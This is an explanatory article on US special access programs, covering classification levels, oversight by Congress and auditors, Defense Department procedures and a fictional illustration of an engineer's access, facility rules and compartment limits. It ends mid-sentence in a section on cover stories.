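# Special access programs and compartmented security in classified weapons development

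## What is a special access program?

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) defines a special access program (SAP) as a program for a specific class of classified information, with safeguarding and access requirements that exceed the normal ones for information at the same classification level. The United States government creates a SAP when it judges the ordinary rules too weak. The added rules limit who may learn the information, where they may handle it and, in some cases, who may know that the program exists. The best-known SAPs belong to the Department of Defense, which has used them to develop stealth aircraft and other advanced weapons.

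Strictly speaking, a special access program (SAP) is the set of security controls that protects secrets about a weapon, such as a bomber. The name can mislead because "program" in defense work ordinarily means the thing being built, in this case the bomber itself. In practice, people use "SAP" for both the controls and the work they protect. Under the Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), officials group similar secrets in a single SAP, which several offices with different weapons can share.

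Most Defense Department special access programs (SAPs) cover weapons development. According to the Pentagon's security training center, cited in The War Zone's *Special Access Programs And The Pentagon's Ecosystem Of Secrecy*, 75 to 80 percent of the department's SAPs cover the research, testing and purchase of new technology. The rest protect sensitive intelligence operations or military activities.

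### Levels, clearances and access

The United States classifies information at three levels, based on the harm expected from a leak. Information is confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, secret if the damage would be serious, and top secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The official who classifies the information must be able to identify or describe the damage, and must choose the lower level when in significant doubt about which applies.

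Obama allowed no terms for classified information other than confidential, secret and top secret, except where a statute provides them, so there is no level above top secret. A special access program (SAP) is a separate restriction that officials add to a level, and one program can hold material at all three levels. A document's heading shows both the level and the program. For example, a secret page in a fictional program nicknamed MEDIAN BELL would be marked SECRET//SPECIAL ACCESS REQUIRED-MEDIAN BELL.

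Classification levels are an imprecise measure of how much a secret matters. Hundreds of Defense Department officials have the authority to make the initial decision to classify information, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*. In an August 2026 notice to industry, the Air Force complained of high error rates and frequent over-classification. In October 2026 the deputy secretary of defense ordered a small trial of an Air Force system that uses AI to help classify information. When officials label too much information "secret", the label is a poor guide to which secrets matter most, and that strengthens the case for extra protection for those few.

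A clearance is a finding that a person is trustworthy enough to see information up to a given level, but it does not entitle the holder to see any of it. Obama set three conditions for access to any classified information: a favorable finding of eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know. Need-to-know means that someone in the executive branch has determined that the person requires specific information to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized government function. An engineer who designs submarine sonar may hold a top secret clearance throughout a career without ever needing to know how a bomber appears on radar. Even a former president needs an official to waive the need-to-know rule before reading classified files.

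In everyday classified work, the person who holds a document often decides on the spot whether a colleague needs it. A SAP takes that decision away from the individual holder. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) sets four conditions for entry:

- a valid need-to-know;
- the necessary clearance;
- approved personnel security prerequisites, which can go beyond those for the clearance;
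- a contribution to the program's execution or oversight.

A top secret clearance therefore satisfies one of the four conditions for access. The requirement to contribute to the program excludes people who would merely find the knowledge useful, and officials must keep the number admitted to the minimum necessary. Those who qualify go through a read-in, which consists of a briefing and a signed agreement and gives them access to that program only. A central office keeps a single register of who has access to each program.

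The 2024 policy also allows somewhat wider access. When officials judge need-to-know, they are to consider a person's possible role in related programs, and they may grant that person access to similar information elsewhere so that people can collaborate. This suggests that the Department had come to see drawbacks in restricting access too tightly.

### Intelligence compartments and nuclear secrets

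Writers often confuse SAPs with two other systems of restricted access that look similar from outside. Each has its own subject matter and authority.

Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) covers intelligence sources, methods and analysis, and the Director of National Intelligence runs its compartments. One of these, Talent-Keyhole, dates from 1960 and protected photographs from the first American reconnaissance satellites. The government wanted to hide both what the photographs showed and how good the camera was, since a rival who saw a sharp enough print could work out what to cover up. Much SCI needs protection both for its content and for what it reveals about its source. Even an unremarkable report may expose the agent, intercepted channel or satellite that produced it.

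Restricted Data is the category for nuclear secrets, such as the internal design of a hydrogen bomb. It is based on a statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, while ordinary classification rests mainly on presidential authority. The Supreme Court has repeatedly traced that authority to the president's constitutional role as commander in chief, though the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* notes that the Court did so in passing remarks with no binding force. A president can rewrite the ordinary rules by executive order, but only Congress can change the nuclear statute, so Obama left Restricted Data out of his own rules. Nuclear information that fits the statutory definition is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, without any official having to classify it, so lawyers call it "born secret." The Department of Energy has its own clearances, Q and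 L, which The War Zone treats as roughly equal to top secret and secret.

A typical SAP protects a military capability. For example, the public knows that the B-21 Raider, a stealth bomber built by Northrop Grumman, exists, but its technical details remain under special access controls. A bomber that carries nuclear weapons can involve all three systems, with its stealth features in a SAP, its warheads under Restricted Data, and the intelligence about enemy air defenses in SCI. A person admitted to one does not automatically have access to the others.

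The border between SAPs and SCI is less clear than this suggests. Obama classed programs about intelligence sources and methods as special access programs and gave the Director of National Intelligence the power to create them. The intelligence agencies prefer to call theirs "controlled access programs." The two sets are close enough that the Department of Defense makes one of its under secretaries responsible for preventing conflicts between their names and abbreviations.

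### What the government admits

SAPs differ in how much the government will say about them. Officials may confirm that an acknowledged program exists, but they keep its technologies, materials or techniques secret. The B-21 is an example. Funding for acknowledged programs is mostly visible in the published budget.

The existence of an unacknowledged program, informally called a "black program," is itself secret from everyone outside it. Its funding appears in classified parts of the budget or under misleading headings. The War Zone cites the RQ-170, an American reconnaissance drone, as an example from before its official disclosure. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that has long tracked government secrecy, cites Timber Wind, a nuclear-powered rocket project. Both cases show that a program's status can change. The government may acknowledge a program once its aircraft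 is flying too often to hide, or once secrecy is no longer worth the trouble.

A waived program is an unacknowledged program that the secretary of defense has exempted from the normal reports to Congress, on the ground that those reports would harm national security. A handful of people in Congress are still told about it, but popular accounts disagree about which ones. The Federation of American Scientists says they are eight senior members of the congressional defense committees. The War Zone, relying on a book about covert action, describes a different eight, the "Gang of Eight", which includes the party leaders of both chambers. The Department of Defense's 2024 rules match neither account exactly. Under these rules, the chair and the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) of each defense and intelligence committee may have access to programs within that committee's jurisdiction,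 along with the staff directors and one security manager.

### Programs inside programs

The Department of Defense also restricts access within its SAPs. It structures them using compartmentation, which means dividing secret work so that each person sees only the part their job requires.

SAPs are organized in layers. An umbrella groups related secrets and contains compartments, which contain sub-compartments that can run several layers deep. In an invented example, an umbrella might cover combat aircraft, a compartment might cover methods of avoiding radar, and a sub-compartment might cover the recipe for one coating. Officials must place each secret at the lowest layer possible, which keeps the recipe away from people who only need to know how the finished aircraft performs. Every umbrella, compartment and sub-compartment counts as a SAP in its own right, including those that hold no secrets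 of their own and exist only to organize the ones below. Any figure for the number of programs therefore depends heavily on how the counter treats the layers.

The Federation of American Scientists quotes earlier Pentagon rules that listed "compartments, sub-compartments, and projects" in descending order. The 2024 rules have no separate project layer, but the term still appears in histories and conversation, where it usually means a single piece of work at the bottom of the structure.

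People in one compartment may not know that another exists. The separation is mainly a protection against foreign spies, but The War Zone also gives a commercial reason. Two companies from the same industry may be working on different parts of one program, and compartments stop them from taking each other's trade secrets.

The 2024 reform also distinguished programs that the Department wants to share widely across the armed forces from those it wants to restrict more tightly. Commanders cannot plan to use a weapon they do not know about, and this problem grows as a program moves from research toward deployment.

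### Origins

*Security Classified and Controlled Information* (Relyea, 2008) traces the American classification system to the way the armed forces protected information around the time of the First World War. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*, President Franklin Roosevelt issued the first executive order on classification, Executive Order 8381, in 1940. The order recognized three grades, restricted, confidential and secret, and top secret was added later.

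The Second World War showed that grades alone were not enough. British and American codebreakers were reading German and Japanese messages, and one careless remark could have led the enemy to change its ciphers. The Allies therefore used codewords such as Ultra for the decoded messages and kept lists of the people allowed to see them. An officer not on the list could not see them, whatever his rank. In the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, most workers did not know what they were helping to make. The codebreakers' lists later developed into the compartments of SCI, and nuclear law came to protect information about the bomb as Restricted Data.

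Special access for other military secrets began more haphazardly. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower issued Executive Order 10501, which took the power to classify away from 28 government bodies and abolished the "restricted" grade. The War Zone reports that parts of the Pentagon did not want to lose control over who saw their secrets, so they invented "special access" labels that had no formal authority. According to the site, they had used "restricted" to keep information from people who were cleared but did not need it. This explanation is probably incomplete, because "restricted" was the lowest grade and gave weak protection to the most sensitive work. The spread of the labels is better documented. In 1973 a report by the congressional Committee on Government Operations found dozens of unauthorized access and distribution markings in use across the executive branch, some of them in agencies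 that had no power to classify anything.

President Richard Nixon gave existing special access controls a legal basis in Executive Order 11652, which he signed on March 8, 1972. The modern special access program (SAP) developed from that framework. Through the 1970s and into the 1980s, the Pentagon used these controls almost entirely for buying and developing weapons.

Aircraft became the most famous of the black programs. The Central Intelligence Agency had already kept spy planes and satellites secret in the 1950s and 1960s. In the late 1970s, the Air Force began building stealth aircraft under similar secrecy, using shapes and materials that return very little energy to a radar. Much of this work went to Lockheed's advanced development group, informally called the Skunk Works, which the engineer Clarence "Kelly" Johnson founded in 1943. Johnson put a small team in one place, limited outsiders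 and paperwork, and let the team build and fly prototypes quickly.

Admirers of black programs often credit secrecy itself for results like these. The War Zone argues that secrecy frees engineers from interference and lets them fail without publicity, but also that classified work costs far more than open work and can protect bad projects from people who would have stopped them. Both claims are plausible, and the site gives examples of each but measures neither. Judging between them requires knowing what the secrecy kept from rivals and for how long, and how much it raised spending, slowed the work and weakened oversight.

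## Who may create a special access program, and who checks it?

Section 4.3 of Executive Order 13526 allows six officials to create a SAP: the attorney general, the director of national intelligence, and the secretaries of state, defense, energy and homeland security. Their principal deputies can also create one. Anyone else needs the president's authorization.

Unless a statute requires the program, the official must specifically find that the threat to the information, or its vulnerability, is exceptional and that the normal criteria for deciding who may see information at that level are too weak to protect it. An official therefore cannot justify a SAP just by showing that a leak would do grave damage, since top secret classification already covers that case.

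The same officials must keep the number of programs to "an absolute minimum", admit a reasonably small number of people to each, and review every program once a year. Obama set no numerical limit on programs or people, so the effect of these rules depends on how strictly each department applies them.

### The life of a Defense Department program

In the Department of Defense, special access program central offices do most of this work. The military services and several senior Pentagon officials each have one, and a Department-wide central office oversees the whole system. Its director reports directly to the deputy secretary of defense.

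Proposals go to a working group made up mostly of central office directors. If its members disagree, the matter goes to a senior review group and then, if necessary, to the Special Access Program Oversight Committee. The deputy secretary chairs this committee, and its members include the under secretaries and the vice chiefs of the services. Under Department of Defense Directive 5205.07, the finance, legal and cost-analysis offices are full members of the oversight committee but have no vote in the working group. An undisputed proposal can therefore advance without a vote from the cost specialists.

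Suppose that an Air Force laboratory finds a new way to jam an enemy radar. Under the Department of Defense's Instruction 5205.11, the Air Force asks the Department-wide central office to open a project. The office gives the project a number and places it in a temporary umbrella. The Air Force then has 45 days to submit a plan, which must:

- describe the secret in plain language;
- explain why ordinary classification would not protect it;
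- propose whether the program should be acknowledged or unacknowledged;
- say where the secret belongs in the existing structure of programs;
- recommend whether to share it with foreign governments;
- set the conditions under which special protection should end.

The working group can add the jamming method to an existing SAP, recommend a new one or reject the request. If nobody decides within 210 days, the project ends automatically unless a senior official grants a waiver. This deadline stops a service from getting special protection indefinitely by leaving a request open.

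The deputy secretary must approve any new umbrella and any SAP created for a secret that is "new and novel." If the working group agrees, the central office director can approve other compartments and sub-compartments and add secrets to existing programs. This delegation seems to conflict with Obama's order, which let only the secretary and the deputy create SAPs in the Department, because the Department counts every compartment as a SAP. The Department does not explain this, but it may see such a compartment as a rearrangement of secrets that its leaders have already approved.

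Before creating a new umbrella, the director must notify the congressional defense committees in writing and wait 30 days. The statute behind this rule applies the wait to any SAP, but the instruction mentions it only for umbrellas. The Department has committed to telling the committees when the set of secrets under SAP protection changes. But it expects new umbrellas to be rare, so if officials apply the wait only to umbrellas, most new secrets will come under SAP protection without a 30-day wait.

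Once the program is running, officials must begin telling military planners about the jammer as soon as they expect it to have an operational effect within 36 months. The Air Force must normally nominate the jammer for use in war plans at least 18 months before it is due to enter service. Each year the oversight committee considers whether the secret still needs special protection and whether any waived program should stay waived. The deputy secretary both approves new programs and chairs the committee that decides whether they continue, so the annual review is a check within a single chain of command.

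To close the program, the Air Force submits a proposal to the working group and prepares a plan for the program's contracts, property, records and audits. The central office director can approve closing a compartment, but only the deputy secretary can approve closing an umbrella. A closed program's information remains secret. Officials may archive the program, which keeps the old restrictions in place and leaves only a few central offices with access. They may instead terminate it by moving its information to ordinary classification or to another SAP.

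### The 2023 reform

By 2023 some Pentagon leaders thought it had too many SAPs. John Plumb, then the assistant secretary for space policy, said publicly that their use "has kind of spiraled out of control", according to ExecutiveGov. He said the restrictions made it harder to share information with allies and between programs. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks had already ordered a review across the Department, and in July 2023 she issued a memo on reform that the Department incorporated into its 2024 directive and instruction.

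Those rules set up a lasting structure of umbrellas and compartments, and officials must fit new secrets into it wherever they can. The rules also changed who approves access. The services can delegate that decision to the lowest practical level for programs meant for wide use across the armed forces, but central office staff or the program manager still make it for more restricted programs.

The number of programs, which Obama demanded be kept to a minimum, is a weak test of this reform. That number can fall while the amount of restricted information stays the same or grows, if officials put more secrets into each program.

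In late 2023 Hicks signed a separate classification policy that discouraged SAPs for space programs. Officials now need a technical reason to restrict a space program this way and cannot rely on a service's general policy, Breaking Defense (2024) reported. In May 2024, the Air Force's head of space acquisition told the Senate that most Space Force satellites were still under SAP restrictions based on a 2004 policy, according to Janes.

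### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Congress first required regular reports on the Pentagon's SAPs in December 1987. The law's terms suggest that members were worried about money and wanted a complete list. The first report had to show how much the president had requested and Congress had appropriated for SAPs in each of the previous five years. Congress also required a notice and justification for every existing and new program.

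Under the 1987 law, Congress learned of some decisions only after they were made. The Pentagon had up to 30 days to report a change in a program's status, and it did not have to wait before starting a new program. Congress tightened both rules in 1990, and the waiting period for new programs took effect in October 1991.

The law is now section 119 of title 10 of the U.S. Code. Its subsections work as follows:

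- (a) By March 1 each year, the secretary of defense must report the total requested for SAPs in the next budget. For each program, the report must give a brief description, the major milestones, the actual cost in every past year and the estimated total cost. It must also estimate the cost for the current year, the budget year and each of the four years after that. If a multiyear budget has already funded the next year, the secretary reports that amount and any additional request.
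- (b) By February 1, the secretary must give notice of each new program and justify its special status. This report must estimate the total cost and identify existing programs with similar technology or a similar mission, which helps members to spot duplication.
- (c) The secretary must normally give 14 days' notice before changing a program's classification or making its secrets public.
- (d) The secretary must promptly tell the committees, with reasons, about any change in the criteria for designating SAPs.
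- (e) The secretary may leave information out of the reports under (a), (b) and (c) if including it would harm national security. The secretary must decide this case by case and give the missing information, with a justification, to the chair and the senior minority member of each defense committee.
- (f) Nobody may start a program until the defense committees have received notice and 30 days have passed.
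- (g) The "defense committees" are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers, together with the defense subcommittees of Appropriations.

Subsection (e) is the basis for waived programs. By law the secretary has to give the withheld details only to those senior members, though Department rules also give access to a few others, such as the committees' staff directors. The waiver does not cover the notice and 30-day wait in subsection (f). Read literally, the statute still requires the secretary to tell the committees that a waived program exists, even if only a few members and staff learn what it does.

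The law may no longer require the annual reports. According to an editorial note in the official edition of the Code, the reporting requirements in subsections (a) and (b) ended on December 31, 2021, under a law passed five years earlier. The note does not cover the notice, waiver or waiting-period provisions, or establish whether Congress has since restored the reporting requirements. The U.S. Code's *Special access programs* shows that the statute's text was unchanged in August 2026, and the Department's 2024 rules still provide for annual reviews and reports to Congress.

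Congress has also tried to stop officials from avoiding these duties by relabeling programs. Since 2016 it has required similar reports on programs under "alternative compensatory control measures", which are need-to-know restrictions less strict than those of a SAP. A 2021 law barred the Pentagon and the intelligence chief from taking away the defense committees' existing access to classified programs, according to the legal summary site PolicyRisk.

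### Parallel laws

Separate statutes cover SAPs and similar programs elsewhere in the government.

| Programs | Who in Congress receives notice | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | Defense committees | 30 days |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | Defense committees | 30 days, but the administrator may waive it |
| Intelligence agencies | Intelligence and Appropriations committees and the four party leaders | None, but notice must come first |
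| Most other departments | Party leaders, committees with jurisdiction and two general oversight committees | 30 days |
| Programs that no other law covers | The four party leaders | 30 days |

The National Nuclear Security Administration runs the nuclear weapons program within the Department of Energy. The agency's law, *Congressional oversight of special access programs* in the U.S. Code, closely follows the Pentagon's but also lets the agency's head waive the 30-day wait on national security grounds. Other departments have less room to withhold details, because a U.S. Code provision dating from 1993 requires their leaders to give the oversight committees any information they omit from a regular report.

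The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs* requires intelligence agencies to notify Congress before they create a controlled access program or any compartment or sub-compartment within it. This is more explicit than the Pentagon's statute, which does not mention compartments. The director of national intelligence must also brief Congress on every such program at least twice a year. In December 2024 Congress barred agencies from spending money on new programs and compartments before giving notice. It also required notice before an agency moves a capability out of a controlled access program, including into a special access program, with exceptions for urgent counterintelligence problems and reorganizations. Without that requirement, an agency could move a project from one set of committees' oversight to another's without telling the first.

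In 2022 Congress passed a law for sensitive programs outside all these systems, including any that the president orders directly. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law* requires a briefing for the four party leaders before anyone spends money on such a program.

### Carve-outs and their inspectors

Private companies do much of the work on SAPs. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) normally inspects companies that hold classified contracts. A carve-out removes a contract from DCSA inspection, so fewer outsiders learn about the program.

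By July 2029, every part of the Defense Department that still relies on the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency to inspect its special access program contractors must choose another security office to do it. The new inspectors must at least match the standards and inspection frequency required by the ordinary industrial security rules.

The main weakness is a lack of independence, since the organization that manages the program also chooses who inspects its contractors. Inspectors who already know the program can recognize a serious lapse, but they may be less willing to report problems that would embarrass their own service. Joint inspections under guidance from the central office reduce this risk somewhat.

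Carve-outs affect security inspections but do not exempt a company from financial audits. The central office must arrange for the Defense Contract Audit Agency to examine SAP contracts. It must give the auditors the information they need while limiting detailed briefings. Auditors can still check a bill, but they may find it harder to judge whether the work was worth doing because they know so little about it.

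### What members of Congress and auditors can see

Members of the defense committees may see every SAP within their committee's jurisdiction except waived ones. They get little help in understanding these programs, since the Department bars members' personal staff from all its SAPs. On each committee, one professional staff member from each party may have access to all non-waived programs, and the committee can request access to particular programs for others. Each of the four party leaders may also nominate one staff member for access to all the Department's SAPs.

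A member of Congress can read a cost estimate for a secret aircraft but cannot ask a personal adviser to check it. For a waived program, the few people with access have to judge both the technology and the budget largely by themselves. Members outside the defense and intelligence committees can ask to see a non-waived program. If a committee's chair or senior minority member objects, the executive branch settles the dispute, through the secretary or deputy secretary of defense.

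The Department also controls how information reaches the committees. Employees must notify the central office when they brief Congress on a SAP, and contractors need its approval before they hand over any SAP material. The Federation of American Scientists drew attention to a similar, earlier Air Force policy from 2010, which forbade both employees and companies to brief members or their staff without central office approval. Congress has given some protection to outsiders who work on intelligence activities by requiring their secrecy agreements to state that they do not bar disclosures to Congress.

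In an October 2025 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered Department personnel to coordinate all contact with Congress through the legislative affairs office, except for the inspector general's office, according to Breaking Defense. Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, objected and called on the Pentagon to return to working with the committee, CBS News reported. The memo covers far more than SAPs, but informal conversations are one way members learn what to ask about a secret program.

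Employees who lose access to a program may also find it harder to contest the decision. In January 2026 the Air Force ended in-person and online hearings for SAP access appeals, according to the Dayton Daily News' *Air Force ends in-person hearings for ‘Special Access Program’ appeals*. A deputy director of the central office now decides appeals by reviewing the documents, and the director has final authority. A lawyer quoted by Federal News Network (2026) called the Air Force memo unclear and said people might keep much the same protection if they could still submit written responses.

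Auditors outside the Department have conditional access to SAPs. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, can obtain access for its staff for specific projects. The Department first consults the senior members of the defense committees, unless a law already assigns the office the work. The Pentagon's inspector general works inside the Department. Under the Inspector General Act, the secretary can stop an audit or investigation to protect national security, but Congress must then receive an explanation. The Information Security Oversight Office, which monitors classification across the government, also has a right of access, but a department may limit it to the office's director and one other employee, or to the director alone for extraordinarily sensitive programs.

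The Pentagon's independent weapons testing office provides a more technical check, since its director selects secret weapons programs for oversight of their operational testing. Hegseth ordered staff cuts at the office in May 2025, and by August 2026 the Pentagon had also ended its public reports. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that officials said the cuts would save money, while critics warned of costly mistakes. The public reports were of little use for checking black programs, so the staff cuts could matter more if they leave fewer people to examine weapons that outside experts cannot see.

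### The dispute over unreported programs

In July 2023 David Grusch, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told a House subcommittee under oath that the government had for decades run a secret program to recover and copy craft of "non-human" origin, and had hidden it from Congress. He relied mainly on what other officials had said in interviews and did not claim to have worked on the program.

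The Pentagon denied the allegation. In March 2024 its All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office, which investigates unexplained sightings, published a historical review that found no evidence of such a program. The office concluded that some witnesses had mistaken real but unrelated secret projects for work on alien technology. Compartmentation makes this explanation plausible, since a person who sees only a fragment of a program can easily misunderstand the rest. The review was internal, and outsiders cannot check the secret projects it relied on. But Grusch has produced no public evidence to outweigh it, and the claim about alien craft is far more extraordinary than the claim that officials failed to report a program.

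Congress has since asked for more information about unexplained sightings. According to MeriTalk, the defense policy bill for fiscal 2026 called for briefings on military intercepts, including previously unreported ones since 2004, and for an account of the classification guides that govern such reports. One supporter told DefenseScoop (2025) that the provision on guides responded to longstanding concerns about overclassification. These measures may give Congress more sensor data, but they would do much less to expose a program that its managers never reported, because the committees depend on the executive branch for the list of programs to examine.

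## How does a compartmented program work from day to day?

Suppose the Air Force hires a company to build a radar jammer in an unacknowledged program nicknamed MEDIAN BELL. The company wants one of its engineers, Maria Ortiz, to design the jammer's cooling system. This example is fictional but uses real rules. Most of them come from the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025), which covers both the Department's staff and its contractors.

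### Getting access

Someone who already has access to the program must nominate Ortiz by filling in a program access request that explains why her job requires the information. Her work will involve top secret material, so she needs a final top secret clearance. She must also be enrolled in continuous vetting, which checks for new security concerns while she holds the clearance. Her employer's contract must list the program in an addendum to DD Form 254, the standard form for a contract's security requirements.

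Ortiz then completes a questionnaire about possible security concerns and explains any "yes" answer. Four officials handle her nomination:

- A personnel vetting official checks the paperwork and her clearance. This official can recommend a closer look but cannot reject her.
- The government manager of the program confirms that she needs to know the information.
- The program security officer recommends for or against access, after consulting counterintelligence staff if the questionnaire raised a concern.
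- The access approval authority, who must be a government employee, makes the decision.

The company can nominate Ortiz for the program, but only the government can approve her access. An approval authority who refuses must record a reason, and the nominator may then try again with further justification. Ortiz's clearance depends on a separate background investigation, and once in the program she may have to take random polygraph tests.

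A strong case for access may not be enough, because some programs cap the number of places, called billets. Each billet belongs to a specific job in one organization. Security officers and the computer staff who support the program count toward the cap. An engineer who also works on the program as a military reserve officer takes up two billets, one for each role. If every billet is full, Ortiz may have to wait for someone to leave. A cap forces managers to decide who needs access, but it can also keep out a specialist who would have solved a problem quickly.

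If Ortiz lacked one of the basic requirements, such as the final clearance, a letter of compelling need might still get her into the program. The writer must describe her unusual skills and explain why nobody else is available to do the job. She cannot appeal if the central office rejects the letter.

### Read-in and the classification guide

At her read-in, Ortiz first signs an indoctrination agreement, an enforceable contract with the government. Anyone who refuses to sign gets no access. Once she has signed, a security officer tells her what the program protects and how to handle it.

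Security staff record her access in the central database, the Joint Access Database Environment. Her file holds the questionnaire, the access request and the signed agreement, and later her training, foreign travel, foreign contacts and any security violations. When she visits another site, her hosts check the database to confirm which programs they can discuss with her.

Ortiz also learns the program's nickname, MEDIAN BELL. By military convention, a nickname consists of two unclassified words, while a code word is a single word with a classified meaning. The Department treats the names of its special access programs as sensitive but unclassified. A stranger who overhears "MEDIAN BELL" learns very little, because the secret is that the name refers to a radar jammer.

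To find out which facts are secret, Ortiz consults the classification guide. The Department publishes one guide for each umbrella, with an annex for every compartment that protects secrets of its own. The annexes contain tables that give the classification of specific facts. For the jammer, the entries might look like this:

| Fact | Classification | Who may know it |
|---|---|---|
| The Air Force buys radar jammers | Unclassified | Anyone |
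| The company is building a jammer under MEDIAN BELL | Secret | Everyone in the program |
| How much heat the cooling system must remove | Top secret | Cooling compartment |
| How powerful the jammer's signal is | Top secret | Signals compartment |
| How long the jammer transmits at a time | Top secret | Signals compartment |

The guide settles most questions about what Ortiz can say and to whom. She can talk about cooling methods in general, but she must submit any paper or talk for review at least 60 days before release if it might contain program information.

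Some information is harmless in itself but could point to a secret. Officials can mark it "handle via special access channels only", even if it is unclassified. Only people with access to at least one special access program, or to certain intelligence compartments, may then see it. The Department of Defense acknowledges that this marking hinders collaboration between agencies, and its central office can remove the marking for that reason.

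### Inside the building

On her first day, Ortiz leaves her phone outside a special access program facility (SAPF), a room or building accredited for this work. Security staff ban most personal devices that store, record or transmit information. She can bring in a calculator, a car key fob or a simple step counter, but not a smartwatch with a microphone or a cellular connection. Officials review medical devices individually and must take legal advice before refusing one. Guards may inspect her bag when she arrives and leaves. Facilities with more than about 25 workers normally issue badges, because staff can no longer recognize everyone by sight.

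Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) sets the building standard for both SAPFs and sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the secure rooms for intelligence compartments. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives the detailed requirements. In January 2025 the director of national intelligence required all SCIFs and SAPFs in the United States to meet the standard by the end of 2028, according to the Security Industry Association (2026).

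The walls run from the structural floor to the structural ceiling, so an intruder cannot climb through the space above the ceiling tiles. The Society of American Military Engineers (2024) lists steel or wooden studs, plywood, metal mesh and concrete among the materials, with bars across air duct openings. Builders also add insulation and seal gaps to muffle speech. They typically aim for a sound transmission class of 45 or 50, a rating of how well a wall blocks sound. At 45, someone outside may faintly hear a loud voice but cannot make out the words.

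Computers also give off weak radio signals, which a spy with a receiver might be able to decode. The government calls this problem TEMPEST. Bell Labs engineers discovered during the Second World War that signals from their encryption machines revealed the messages, according to the Society of American Military Engineers' *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire*. Designers can keep equipment far from places that outsiders can reach, filter the power and data lines, or shield the room. DAVIS Construction's *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025) describes shielding with copper or aluminum foil behind the drywall and transparent film on the windows. A TEMPEST specialist must review the plans for every SAPF, but many facilities may not need full shielding, because officials must weigh its cost against a realistic local threat.

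The engineers in the signals compartment work in a separate locked room inside the same facility, because Ortiz and others nearby do not have access to that compartment's secrets. When an outsider visits, an escort stays close by, and a rotating light may warn everyone to put their work away. Paramedics and police can enter in an emergency whatever their clearance, and security officers interview them afterward about what they saw. At night the staff lock the facility with an approved combination lock and set the alarm.

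Before a company starts building a secure room, an accrediting official must approve the concept, the security plan for the construction site and the final design. Staff photograph each phase of construction so that later inspectors have evidence of what is inside the finished walls. The official inspects the facility before anyone uses it, and inspectors return at least every three years. The Department of Defense manual does not include a typical cost or construction time. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that prefabricated rooms may need changes before they qualify, whatever the manufacturer claims, so buying one may not avoid the delay.

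When a program needs secure space quickly, officials can accredit a temporary special access program facility (SAPF) for up to 12 months. They can also let staff discuss special access programs in the private offices and conference rooms of an existing sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), but staff cannot store program documents there without further approval.

### Networks, documents and couriers

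Ortiz designs the cooling system on a computer network that officials have authorized for special access programs. Administrators restrict who can open top secret files on shared drives. They also suspend any top secret account left unused for three months, or sooner if the facility's rules require it. Because the network carries most of the program's information, Ortiz should rarely need to print or carry anything.

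A printed top secret page gets a watermark, a control number and a named custodian. Security staff keep a list of everyone who has seen it. Once a year, the person in charge of the records and a colleague with no responsibility for the documents normally check every item and count its pages. When a page is destroyed, two people with access must do it together and sign a certificate. These rules help investigators work out who could have leaked a missing document, but they cannot stop a reader from memorizing what a document says.

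The Department prefers to send information over a secure network, then by courier. Top secret program material normally needs two couriers, both with access to the program, but a single courier can carry secret material. Couriers travel without drawing attention, usually by car, and need permission to use public transportation or a ride-share service.

With approval, staff can send secret material by registered mail. When they use an approved express service, they ship only from Monday to Thursday and check the delivery date, so the package does not sit in a depot over a weekend. They must not tell the express company that the contents are classified.

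### A request to another compartment

Ortiz needs to know how long the jammer transmits at a time, because short bursts produce less heat than continuous operation. The transmission time belongs to the signals compartment, so the engineer in the next room who knows it isn't allowed to tell her.

One solution is to admit Ortiz to the signals compartment. Someone with access must nominate her, and officials must again decide whether she has a need to know. She can reuse her questionnaire if it is less than a year old and nothing has changed. If they approve, she signs another agreement and attends another briefing, and the database gets another entry.

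A candidate's chances of gaining access depend partly on the type of program. In programs meant for wide use across the armed forces, officials can rely on the vetting for her existing access and count the benefits of collaboration in her favor. Under the Department of Defense's 2024 instruction and 2025 manual, they can do neither in the more restricted programs.

The signals engineers could instead do the calculation themselves and tell Ortiz to design for 6 kilowatts of heat over ten minutes, without explaining how the jammer produces it. This is faster and reveals less, provided the classification guide allows the cooling compartment to have that figure. But she cannot check the calculation or suggest a change to the transmission pattern that would make the jammer easier to cool.

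### Foreign travel

If Ortiz plans a vacation abroad, she must tell her security officer at least 30 days ahead. She gives her destination, dates, passport details and how she will travel, and receives a briefing on the threat from that country's intelligence services. For official trips, the deadline is 14 business days ahead. Even a visit to a foreign embassy in Washington counts as foreign travel.

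An employee with program access must complete a debriefing within five business days of returning from a reportable trip and must report any suspicious contact immediately. Security staff file the details and look for patterns across everyone's travel. An employee who fails to report such a trip in advance may lose access.

### Buying a part without explaining it

The cooling system needs a cold plate, a metal block with channels for liquid coolant. The company could bring a specialist supplier into the program. That supplier would need its own clearance and contract form, and the government's security officer would have to approve before anyone shared classified information with it.

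The company could instead order the plate as an ordinary industrial part. The supplier would learn the plate's size, its material and how much heat it must remove, but not what it is for. The company must still clear the relationship with government contracting and security officials. In early conversations with a possible supplier, the company's staff must keep to general topics and not mention the government agency or the scope of the work.

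The second method exposes fewer secrets and avoids the expense of clearing another company. But a supplier who does not know what a part is for cannot warn Ortiz that she has ordered the wrong one.

### Cover

Some things are too visible to keep quiet about. A supplier wants to know who is paying, and neighbors notice new fences and late-night deliveries. Cover gives such people a false but plausible explanation. Common kinds include:

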